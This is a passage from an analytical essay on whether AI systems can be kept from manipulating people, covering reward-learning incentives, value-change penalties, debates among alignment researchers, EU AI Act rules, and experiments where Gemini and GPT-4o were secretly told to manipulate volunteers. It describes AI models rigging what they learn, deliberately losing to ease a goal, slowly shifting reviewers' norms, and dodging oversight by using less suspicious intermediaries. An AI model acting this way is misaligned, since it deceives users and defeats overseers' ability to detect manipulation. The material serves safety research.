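Over enough time, almost any lasting gain in score will outweigh the initial loss from changing a person. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the AI can permanently change the first into the second and nothing depends on chance. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, an AI that adds up daily scores and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change, however large the initial loss. Suppose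 Bob's conversion were permanent, and the converted Bob scored each day only 0.01 points higher than natural Bob would have. Natural Bob scores the first day -100 instead of 10, a loss of 110 points that the AI would recover after about 11,000 days, or 30 years.

With the video titles, planning further ahead has the opposite effect. An AI that plans one day ahead exaggerates, because exaggerating earns 3 points that day and a plain title earns 2. Over ten days, exaggerating on the first day earns at most 12 points, while plain titles earn 20, so an AI that plans ten days ahead keeps the titles plain, at least until the last day. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

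Chatbots may have a similar problem with short-term approval. Developers often train them with a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether such a model favours replies that could weaken users' control over their own decisions, such as a direct answer to someone who asks the chatbot to make a value judgement for them. The model did not strongly favour these replies, but it sometimes picked them over available alternatives, perhaps because people like them in the short term.

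No single plan length is therefore safe for every kind of influence. A designer who shortens the plan to stop an AI from converting Bob may give it a reason to mislead the viewer.

### A penalty for changing values

Another approach lets an AI plan ahead but penalises it for changing people's values. The AI researcher Max Harms suggested this as a stopgap because he didn't know how to formally define the difference between counsel and manipulation. The penalty applies to both, and it depends on how far a person's values end up from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, since the discussion might change what they value.

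The penalty gives the wrong result when someone other than the AI is manipulating the person. Suppose that if Mara's AI does nothing, the buyer will drug her drink and she will come to want to sell her bakery. If the AI knocks over the glass, she will still want to keep the bakery. That differs from the baseline, in which she wants to sell, so the AI is penalized for protecting her. If the AI had already scared the buyer off by accident, it could reduce the penalty by drugging her itself. The no-departure rule has the same flaw.

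One fix would be to compare the AI with a version of itself that pauses for a minute, instead of one that never acts. Mara's values hardly change in a minute, so the AI could help her lock the door against the buyer. But its designers would then have to make sure changes too small to matter in one minute still counted when they added up over a year.

### Learning what people want without rigging the answer

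An AI that learns what people want while acting on what it has learned so far has a particular reason to influence them, because their answers determine its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who lets a parent choose whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. The child would score 10 as a banker, by a banker's standards, but only 1 as a doctor, by a doctor's, because banking is easier to succeed at. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so asks the mother to get the higher score.

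They call this kind of learning riggable, because the child's choice of whom to ask affects which goal the child expects to end up with. Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same for any two policies π and π′:

E[R | π] = E[R | π′]

If the child thinks each parent is equally likely to say either career, asking one is as good as asking the other, so the child can't rig the answer.

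Even when learning is unriggable, an AI can have a reason to change its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can choose to reverse the goal, so that it scores by losing. There is still an even chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses the goal.

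Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, that learning should be uninfluenceable. The right reward function then depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover by asking questions but can't change. The child's learning would meet this condition if the parents were certain to agree.

An AI that can rig its learning may also avoid learning anything. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as a program moving around a small grid. Reaching some money scored 10 points by the banker's standard, reaching a stethoscope scored 1 point by the doctor's, and each move subtracted 0.1. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor" if asked, but the program didn't ask them. Until it had an answer, it gave each career half the weight, so going straight for the money counted as 4.9 points. By the doctor's standard, it scored -0.1, when it could have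 scored 0.9. Similarly, an AI might put off asking Mara whether she wants to keep the bakery if it expected an answer that would be hard to satisfy.

The proposed remedy is to tie the goal to something the AI can't influence. If we tell an AI to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change the goal. If we tell it to pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write the note itself. But if the goal is what someone would have written had we never switched the AI on, forging a note is useless again, because it doesn't change what the person would have written.

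If an AI had to serve what Mara would have wanted without its influence, it would have nothing to gain by making her wants easier to satisfy. But it might still manipulate her. If it concluded that she would have wanted to keep the bakery, it could lie to her about a buyer to stop her from selling.

The remedy also requires designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can change while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. They add that even a rule such as "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent". *Corrigibility Transformation* instead proposes getting an AI to accept corrections by rewriting its goal so that it gains nothing from blocking them, but the AI then has to pursue the goal short-sightedly.

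### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Farquhar and colleagues apply a similar idea to everything an AI might gain by changing someone. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and if deliberate action could easily do harm there. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then train the AI to ignore any reward that it gets by way of the delicate part. If a is an action and Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed after some default action, the AI maximises

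U(a, Z₀)

which is the total reward it would get if it took action a but the delicate part developed as in Z₀.

In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes so much time that the ice cream is worth only 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new objective treats the person's position as delicate, so the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains it nothing, and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot detects this and takes the short way. It also has no reason to pull them out, because it has no stake in where they are.

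Suppose an AI earns a commission if Mara sells. Under this objective, talking her into wanting to sell is useless, because the calculation uses the wants she would have had anyway. Finding a better offer could still earn the commission, since she might accept it without any change in what she wants. But she can't accept an offer she hasn't heard of, so the designers have to treat her knowledge of the offer as separate from her wants. If they make everything in her head delicate, the AI gains nothing by telling her about the offer.

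Designers have to decide in every application which parts of a person's state to treat as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, on the grounds that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. A company that profits from loyalty might define good service loosely. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies will often develop AI under economic pressures that conflict with users' well-being.

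In the simulation, people's preferences drifted less than they did under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing an AI's incentive to change people protects them only if they are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to harm them. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. People's politics may be fairly stable, since most people hear arguments from many directions and can think critically about them. But if the articles that interest someone most also radicalise them, an AI designed only to interest them will do harm even without an incentive to change their views.

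The method also needs a prediction of how the person would have changed without the AI's action. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects run over several steps, experiments alone can't establish this, so designers must simulate it or make further assumptions. Designers therefore still need a model of how Mara's wants change, even though they don't have to say which wants she should have.

### Fanatics and yes-men

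Armstrong's *Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes a way to check whether an AI still has a stake in what people want. Suppose an AI has to satisfy whatever Mara wants, and makes her want to stack trays because that earns the most points. If we multiply the points for polishing spoons by a hundred, it will make her want to polish spoons instead. An AI that couldn't change what she wants would ignore this adjustment, because she has no wish to polish spoons. So if small changes to the AI's scoring greatly change what people end up wanting, the AI is probably manipulating them.

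The test catches an AI that turns people into fanatics. But an AI could instead turn Mara into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. This would be useful to the AI under almost any scoring, so changing the points wouldn't change what it did to her, and the test would miss it. Armstrong concludes that the idea fails for this reason.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggested checking whether the result depends on the person. If an AI wants everyone to choose pink ponies, they will all choose pink ponies, whatever they were like before. People who receive honest advice will make different choices, because they started with different wants. This test would probably catch the yes-men, who would all end up equally agreeable. But it might also catch a good maths teacher, whose pupils all learn to give the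 same answer to the same sum.

### Explaining without caring about the result

Byrnes rejects the idea of an AI with no stake in what we end up wanting, though he thinks it has a lot of merit and fits our ordinary intuitions about manipulation. He rejects it because he most wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to us. He would like it to behave like a disagreeable nerd who notices where we are confused and keeps looking for better ways to correct us. Such an AI would deliberately try to change our beliefs, and since beliefs and wants are entangled, it would also affect what we want.

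Mara needs a notary who notices that she has misunderstood page twelve of the contract and explains it again. A notary who didn't care whether she understood it could read all forty pages aloud to her and leave.

One commenter replied that the AI could try to help us fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If we understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't try to get around the prejudice. This is roughly how we expect a good teacher to treat a controversial subject, and it answers much of Byrnes's objection. But someone still has to choose which evidence to explain, as when the buyer showed Mara the bakery's accounts and said nothing about investments.

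Another commenter would let an AI influence beliefs only in permitted ways, which would often ignore later effects. When people asked it a question, it would help them understand the answer without considering what they might do as a result. If it was helping a company write rules for AI behaviour and thought one rule was a mistake, it could leave a note explaining why, but it couldn't slant the rest of its advice to get the rule changed. The commenter accepts that this would make the AI less useful. The restriction would also be hard to enforce, because the AI would have to know how its advice might change the rules without using that knowledge to choose its words.

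Byrnes had also objected to Harms's penalty because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied by distinguishing values from plans. The AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they cared about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Harms gave the example of learning, on a drive home, that an accident had closed the road. He took a detour, but he still wanted to get home. After this exchange, Byrnes added a note to his essay saying that he might have overstated the problem. He still didn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he works on.

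The distinction works well for the missing cancellation clause. If the notary tells Mara about it, she changes her plan to sign, but we have no reason to think her values change. The distinction is harder to apply to the stories about pigs, because they may be true. Someone who gives up bacon after hearing them may have started to care about pigs, or she may always have cared about animals' suffering and only now learned how much of it there was. Harms's penalty would apply only in the first case, though she would stop buying bacon in both.

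## Whether manipulation has an exact definition, and whether judgement can replace one

Byrnes also doubts, more fundamentally, whether manipulation is definite enough for anyone to build a rule against it into an AI. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of the will.

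### Tracing an action back to a will

Byrnes thinks that we explain what someone did by following the causes back until we reach somebody's will. If Mara signs because she has decided to retire, we stop at her decision. If she signs because the buyer told her she could cancel, we trace the signing back through her to the buyer, and she seems to have been his instrument. We assign blame in the same way. Someone who tricks a friend into unknowingly robbing a bank is at least partly responsible for the robbery, because it resulted from the trickster's will.

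We can only trace a decision back to a person's will and stop there if nothing caused the will. But Mara's decision to retire has causes too, perhaps a bad back and a talk with her sister. Byrnes thinks we overlook such causes because of how we experience surprise. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict each movement of his hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach his mouth, and so thinks of him as wanting coffee. The surprise seems to come from something inside the man, but it comes from what the watcher doesn't know. The more we learn about the causes of a choice, the less free it seems. For example, someone who knows that an empty stomach releases a hunger hormone may feel slightly controlled by the hormone.

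The better we can predict someone, the harder it is to say which of their actions are their own. An AI that could predict what Mara would sign after any possible conversation would treat the talk with her sister and the buyer's lie alike, as causes of her signature. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where we don't ask whether the rocks are expressing themselves. He expects a very capable AI to develop concepts that match the world closely. If manipulation isn't among them, a desire not to manipulate people may have little effect on what the AI does.

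Byrnes admits that a mistaken picture can be harmless. The moon seems to follow us when we walk at night, but a NASA engineer who sees this can still plot a course to the moon, because the engineer uses physics to do it. People have also achieved a great deal while believing in an uncaused will, and an early AI might do the same. But Byrnes worries that an AI, like the engineer, might keep a rough human idea of manipulation and ignore it whenever it used its better models to decide what to say.

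He adds that whether we call something counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether we approve of it. We tend to treat the motives we like as our own and the ones we dislike as urges that overcame us. Mara may say that the buyer helped her see sense if she is glad she sold, and that he manipulated her if she regrets it. Byrnes points out that the self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, with "influence" rather than "manipulate" in the title. Approval can't be the whole difference, though, because people sometimes say that they manipulated someone and were right to.

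### Wanting without an uncaused will

Several readers replied that we can describe wanting, and even manipulation, without an uncaused will. One pointed to control theory, the branch of engineering that covers systems such as thermostats and autopilots. There, a system controls for something if it keeps reducing the gap between how things are and some target. Explaining where the target came from doesn't make it any less real. *Agency from a causal perspective* takes a similar view of Mr Jones, who turns on the sprinkler to make the grass green and probably wouldn't if the grass didn't need water.

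Another reader similarly described deception as giving someone false beliefs that predictably lead them to act in a way that suits the deceiver.

Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday idea can overlap with an exact one, and that it is pointless to argue about whether the first "really" means the second. He mentioned that Dennett defended free will in a 1984 book, then wrote in a new 2015 preface that perhaps we should abandon the term.

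The readers seem right that manipulation doesn't have to involve an uncaused will, and their description of deception covers the buyer's lie, but it doesn't cover the drug. Before the drug, Mara steers towards keeping the bakery, and afterwards she steers just as steadily towards selling it. Both are targets in the engineer's sense, and control theory gives no way to tell which of them is hers. So a good part of Byrnes's argument holds without any claim about free will, because we can say exactly what it is to have a goal but not what it is for someone to change that goal illegitimately.

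One reader tried to fill this gap with an evolutionary definition, in which a person's interests ultimately mean their success in leaving descendants. Influence is counsel if it serves the interests of the person influenced, and manipulation if it serves the influencer's interests at that person's expense. This may help explain why people evolved to care about manipulation, but it is a poor guide to what we should forbid, because talking someone into having more children than they want would often count as counsel.

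### Subgoals that leave each other alone

Wentworth argues, more ambitiously, that any capable mind may already need some form of non-manipulation. Such a mind probably solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones, with a part working on each. A part could often do its job better by taking over the other parts to work on it too. If the parts kept doing this, the mind would never finish anything complicated, so a mind that works must somehow stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, which people may already use without understanding it. His argument is a reason to think that an exact concept of non-manipulation exists, though he admits that it doesn't specify the concept.

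Byrnes answered with an example. Someone wants to wear a sweater to look nice tonight, but it is wet, and the only way to dry it in time is a hot dryer that would shrink it. The person doesn't solve this by deleting the wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind has no separate parts, such as one in charge of drying, that could do so. We attend to one piece of a plan at a time, as we might look at one corner of a large painting, while the rest of the plan still affects what we choose.

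Wentworth replied that the drying part would have no reason to delete the other goal. It would instead draw attention away from that goal, as happens when people get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that people usually notice later and learn from it. The only lesson he drew for AI was the familiar one that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from the times it goes against them.

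Even if the mind has no separate parts, we still need to explain why people consider some ways of influencing their later selves but not others. Another reader pointed out that someone who has to remember to buy food might set a reminder, but wouldn't think of making themselves vomit so as to be hungrier and buy more. One suggestion was that we consider only certain kinds of steps when we plan, so a plan for getting to the shop includes steps like "turn left at the light" but not brainwashing oneself to want only to go to the shop.

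An AI that planned its conversations in such limited terms might well be safer, but its designers would have to choose the terms. Unlike Mara and the buyer, the parts of a mind also serve the same overall goal, so we can say that one part interferes wrongly with another when the interference harms that goal.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, suggest a way to do without a shared goal. Someone in a restaurant can avoid interfering with most of what others there are trying to do, whatever their final aims. An AI might do the same across the whole world. This would give it a reason not to burn down Mara's bakery or block her bank account, since she needs both for almost anything she might want. But Byrnes objects that proposals of this kind can't distinguish counsel from manipulation, because both change people's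 goals.

### Unpredictable people and open options

The link between agency and surprise, which Byrnes treats as a mistake, can also serve as a definition of agency. *Vingean Agency*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, describes what it is like to predict someone who knows more than you do. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. The best the beginner can do is think of the grandmaster as pursuing a goal. If the beginner improved enough to foresee every move, the grandmaster would no longer have this kind of agency for them. Ants have very little of it for Demski because he knows how they find the food in the house, although it is still quicker to think of them as simply finding it.

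One reader of *Vingean Agency* didn't see why it was a problem that agency vanishes under full prediction. With enough computing power, we could follow each molecule and predict that a helium balloon will rise, but this doesn't make density a mistaken idea. Similarly, an AI that could predict Mara neuron by neuron might still find it efficient to think of her as wanting things. This is a good answer to the worry that prediction makes the will an illusion, and it resembles Dennett's point about the Martian who misses a real pattern.

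Demski's definition of agency doesn't give us a definition of manipulation. Byrnes imagines that an AI brainwashes him into wanting to make as many paperclips as possible. If he then pursues that goal with a plan too clever for others to foresee, he still has agency in Demski's sense, because the definition covers whether someone is pursuing a goal and leaves out where the goal came from, which is what matters in a case of brainwashing.

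Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, would protect people's future options instead. They measure a person's agency at time t by adding up the value of the goals open to that person:

F(t) = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + …

Here f rates each goal by how much it would contribute to the person's long-term well-being and how able they are to achieve it. The AI should look for actions that people would approve of and that leave them with a high F. Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has got worse by a penalty factor, so that a large gain in one goal can't make up for the complete loss of another.

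Suppose keeping the bakery is worth 6 to Mara and retiring is worth 4, which makes 10 in total. An AI could do something that raises the value of retirement to 9 and lowers the value of the bakery to 2. The plain total would rise to 11. But if the penalty factor is a quarter, the bakery counts for only 0.5 and the total is 9.5, which is less than the original 10, so the AI has a reason not to do it.

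This protects Mara's hold on the bakery from the drug, but equally from her sister's frank advice, if that advice would lead her to sell. It also relies on f, which already contains an answer to what is good for her. Mitelut and colleagues don't think people always rate their own goals correctly, and they want AI systems to take over more of the rating. Predicting how an action affects everyone's future goals would take an enormous amount of computing, so they suggest that in practice an AI could check its actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That may be sensible, but it replaces the formula with a list that people drew up by arguing and voting.

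### Managing without a definition

*Legitimate Deliberation* also relies on a list. It starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that we should trust our own future opinions, presumably because we will know more by then. The principle has exceptions. In a year, Mara will know less than she does now about what she had for lunch yesterday, and she shouldn't trust what she will think when drunk or exhausted. The essay calls reasoning "legitimate" if we would be right to trust it. It names dozens of features that help make reasoning legitimate, such as valid logic, the absence of an agenda and a chance for others to object, and it assumes that no simple theory covers them all.

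Under this proposal, an AI would learn from people what legitimate reasoning is and help them improve the list. It would also ignore any approval it won by manipulating them, so it would gain nothing from the manipulation. Even so, according to the essay, an AI that learned to avoid many kinds of manipulation but missed a few could still do catastrophic harm.

Some of Byrnes's readers were less worried about this. One argued that telling manipulation from help takes judgement, and that people are capable of it. We could tell an AI not to do anything we would consider manipulation, and to report any doubtful cases. For example, an AI might report that it likes pink ponies and has been describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful. We could then accept this or tell it to stop. We might not get the future we most want, but we could get one that we are satisfied with both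 beforehand and afterwards.

There are good reasons to think judgement can replace an exact definition. Courts have no exact definition of reasonable care, yet they decide every day whether a driver took it. The judges in Odorizzi's case also reached a decision without an exact definition of a person's will. Judges can hear what happened, compare it with earlier cases and correct each other on appeal.

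The European Union has already banned some manipulation by AI without settling what manipulation is. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted by the law firm Covington in *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The ban applies if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, intentionally or not. The technique must also noticeably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk penalties of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance in *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*.

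The Act doesn't define "manipulative". The European Commission published guidelines two days after the ban took effect, but *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Covington's blog Inside Privacy reports that they treat personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative", as long as it doesn't use techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities.

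The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim of these rules as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The ban therefore assumes that there is a decision the person would have made if nobody had impaired her reasoning. This assumption fits the case of the lie, since Mara would have refused if she had known that she couldn't cancel. It fits less well if the dispute is about the price and she had no price in mind before the negotiation began. Somebody also has to decide whether selling harmed her. A court can usually decide that when people lose money or get hurt, but it would struggle with someone who came to value different things over a year of talking to an AI and had no complaint.

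The Act also requires disclosure. From 2 August 2026, businesses must make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission covered these duties in a second set of guidelines, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Disclosure helps people who can correct for an influence once they know its source, as many of us do with advertisements. It would help Mara less after a sleepless night, because she already knows who is keeping her awake.

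In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it has to judge, for instance, how much fear meets that standard for a particular smoker. It shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and if it would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. Like several philosophers' definitions, these rules rest on the assumption that people have a capacity to reason that an influencer can either address or get around.

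A hidden trick that a disclosure notice doesn't reveal may still break the ban, and a company's own rules may prevent harms too small or gradual for a court to deal with. Together, disclosure notices, the ban and company rules could well be good enough for current AI products, if somebody enforces them.

### When the standards move

All of these rules depend on people's sense of what is acceptable, which an AI could change as gradually as it changed Bob's beliefs. Byrnes works on AI that would learn somewhat as a brain does, and offers no opinion on whether the problem affects language models. He would like such an AI to want people to feel good, and also to respect their preferences and follow their norms. The first motive alone might lead the AI to strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip, which the second should prevent. But because the first goal stays fixed while norms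 change, Byrnes worries that the AI might shift the norms towards accepting the heroin drip, perhaps without intending to, and without ever breaking them.

Suppose we could score how pushy a message is from 0 to 100, and reviewers object to any message that scores more than 2 points above what they are used to. They start out used to a score of 10. If an AI's messages become 1 point pushier each month and the reviewers get used to each new level, the messages will reach 70 after five years without an objection. Reviewers who kept their original standards would have objected in the third month. We could keep using the original standards, but then we would also reject any change to them that came from people learning something.

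Mitelut and colleagues simulated how a very weak influence can build up. A simulated person chose repeatedly among four options that gave the same average reward. The value the person placed on each option drifted at random, and over 10,000 choices the person picked all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it predicted the person would value most. Each recommendation raised that option's value slightly, by 1/200 the size of the random changes. In the end, the person got all their reward from a single option.

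Such a small push can matter because random influences mostly cancel out. Over 10,000 random pushes of size 1, up or down, the value typically moves by about 100, while 10,000 pushes of 0.005, all in one direction, move it by 50. An AI that consulted only the person's original values reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift the values preserved the options. The simulated person couldn't get bored, argue or ask a friend, so we can't infer from the result how quickly real people would change.

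One of Byrnes's readers thought an AI that cared about norms would notice what it was doing to them and stop. Most people already understand that heroin would make them feel better but leave them worse off, and they would see a slow campaign to change their minds as a trick. Byrnes had considered this and was unsure whether it would be enough.

The plan to have the AI report doubtful cases met a similar objection. If the AI wanted ponies badly enough, it could arrange for someone less suspicious to ask the questions, or choose methods that sounded harmless even when described honestly. The plan's defender replied that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to detect manipulation and none to get around the rule. That seems right, but it applies only if training has made the AI want to follow instructions more than it wants ponies.

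Another proposal, from the Alignment Research Center, is to consult people whom the AI hasn't influenced. As one of Byrnes's readers explains it, with some uncertainty, the AI would consider everything it might do and predict how the person would turn out after each action. It would take an action only if these future selves approved of it on the whole. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. The selves who saw it would approve, but nearly all the others would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show it. A slow campaign to change someone's standards should also fail this test, since most of the futures wouldn't include it.

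The proposal gives less definite answers about influences that aren't plainly bad. Suppose an experience would make someone care much more about cats than about dogs, and no experience would do the opposite. If the futures with the experience get half the weight, the combined verdict moves about halfway towards cats, but if they get a tenth, it hardly moves. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the person's present views on cats and dogs don't determine which weights are right.

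## Whether manipulation can be detected in practice, and whether training on approval produces it

Because there is no agreed definition of manipulation, people who test AI systems choose a working one, let an AI try to influence volunteers, and measure what happens. Their results bear on two disputes from the earlier sections. The first is whether observers can tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which they would have to do to enforce any rule against it. The second is whether an AI that learns to win people's approval comes to influence them in ways they would reject, as the theory of incentives predicts.

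### Counting manipulative tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. The paper's working definition distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the means of influence. Someone who persuades rationally is open about their aim, gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and lets them think it over. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. On this definition, it does some harm even if it fails to change anyone's mind.

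The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In half of these conversations they also instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics, and in the other half they instructed it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards people gave their opinion again and could back it with money, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements.

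A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. The list resembles the one the judges drew up in Odorizzi's case, but it covers only what the persuader says and omits the time and place. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't.

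The table covers people who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or Gemini argued for. It shows how many had changed sides by the end, calculated from counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| | Read one-sided cards | Talked to Gemini with a secret aim | Talked to Gemini with a secret aim and orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
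| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In conversations about public policy, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but the difference in how many people changed their minds (46 versus 49 per cent) was small enough to be chance. The difference was also small enough to be chance in conversations about investments. In those about supplements, Gemini changed more minds when told to manipulate. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the tactics were the reason.

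In the policy conversations, people were less likely to adopt Gemini's position if it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to if it had made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. For example, Gemini may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

A larger problem is that no participant talked to an honest persuader. DeepMind's definition of rational persuasion requires the persuader to be open about its aim, and Gemini's aim was always secret. So the experiment compares manipulation with a milder kind of hidden influence. It doesn't show whether either works better than an AI that discloses which side it is on and argues from good evidence. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a changed opinion could have come from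 persuasion or manipulation.

People who talked to Gemini tended to agree that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, even when it was instructed to manipulate them. In that case, their average rating on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) was 3.5 for public policy and 3.8 for investments. People's opinions just after a conversation are therefore poor evidence about whether the AI manipulated them.

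### Whether observers agree

An outsider who reads the conversation might do better. DeepMind's researchers checked their labelling model against human readers. The model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples that university experts had labelled. On harder examples, which were replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, it agreed with human readers 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

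Akbulut and colleagues also asked experts to label a small number of the hard examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions. Agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the labelling model, and -0.05 between the experts and ordinary readers. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the model was closer to the experts than ordinary readers were. But 0.15 is so low that it mostly shows how little anybody agreed about these cases.

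Another experiment found more agreement. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these versions had a harmful aim, such as making the person depend on the chatbot, and two had a benign one. In the remaining two, the chatbot had no hidden aim.

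Two trained readers rated 17 of the conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Their scores for how manipulative the chatbot was matched in only 6 conversations, though they were often close (alpha = 0.61). Their scores for how far it had pursued its hidden aim matched in 13 (alpha = 0.80). They also labelled the tactic used in each of 98 replies and agreed on 54.

Seventeen conversations are too few to establish much, but the pattern makes sense. If someone tells you that a chatbot may be trying to make a lonely person depend on it, you can look for that in what it says. To judge how manipulative it was, you also have to decide how much sympathy or flattery is too much for that particular person. Outside an experiment, though, readers have no list of possible hidden aims.

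The disagreement in DeepMind's test arose partly because the test used deliberately hard cases, and it doesn't mean that people can't recognise flagrant manipulation. This broadly fits Sunstein's view that manipulation has clear cases and many borderline ones. But an AI that learns to avoid whatever a labelling model flags will move towards the borderline cases, where the labels are least reliable.

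### Predicting whose beliefs will change

If readers can't agree on which conversations are manipulative, we could measure the conversations' effects on people. Shen and colleagues asked people before and after the chat how far they agreed with a statement related to the hidden aim. When the aim was to make people dependent, for example, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. On average, people's answers moved by about 16 points out of 100, in either direction. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the belief it promoted.

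The researchers then ran four existing methods of detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion on all the conversations. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. Three detectors of lying or manipulation had correlations between -0.02 and 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation was 0.14, for a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was.

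This result means that companies can't use such detectors to estimate how much influence their chatbots have. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the detectors are bad at detecting manipulation, since manipulation can fail and honest advice can change someone's mind a lot. If Mara's sister shifts her opinion by 30 points by going through the accounts, and the buyer shifts it by 2 through flattery, a good detector should flag only the buyer.

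Language models did better when the researchers asked them to read a conversation and predict the person's final answer. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. However, the best model's predictions were still wrong by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for simply predicting that no one would change. The other three models did about as well as that baseline or slightly worse. Giving the models each person's age, income, personality scores and moral values didn't consistently help.

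A detailed profile isn't the same as knowing what someone wants, so this is only weak evidence against the view that one needs a model of the person. The experiment also asked about beliefs only once after the chat, and some people may have gone back to their old opinion by the next morning.

### Many facts, some of them false

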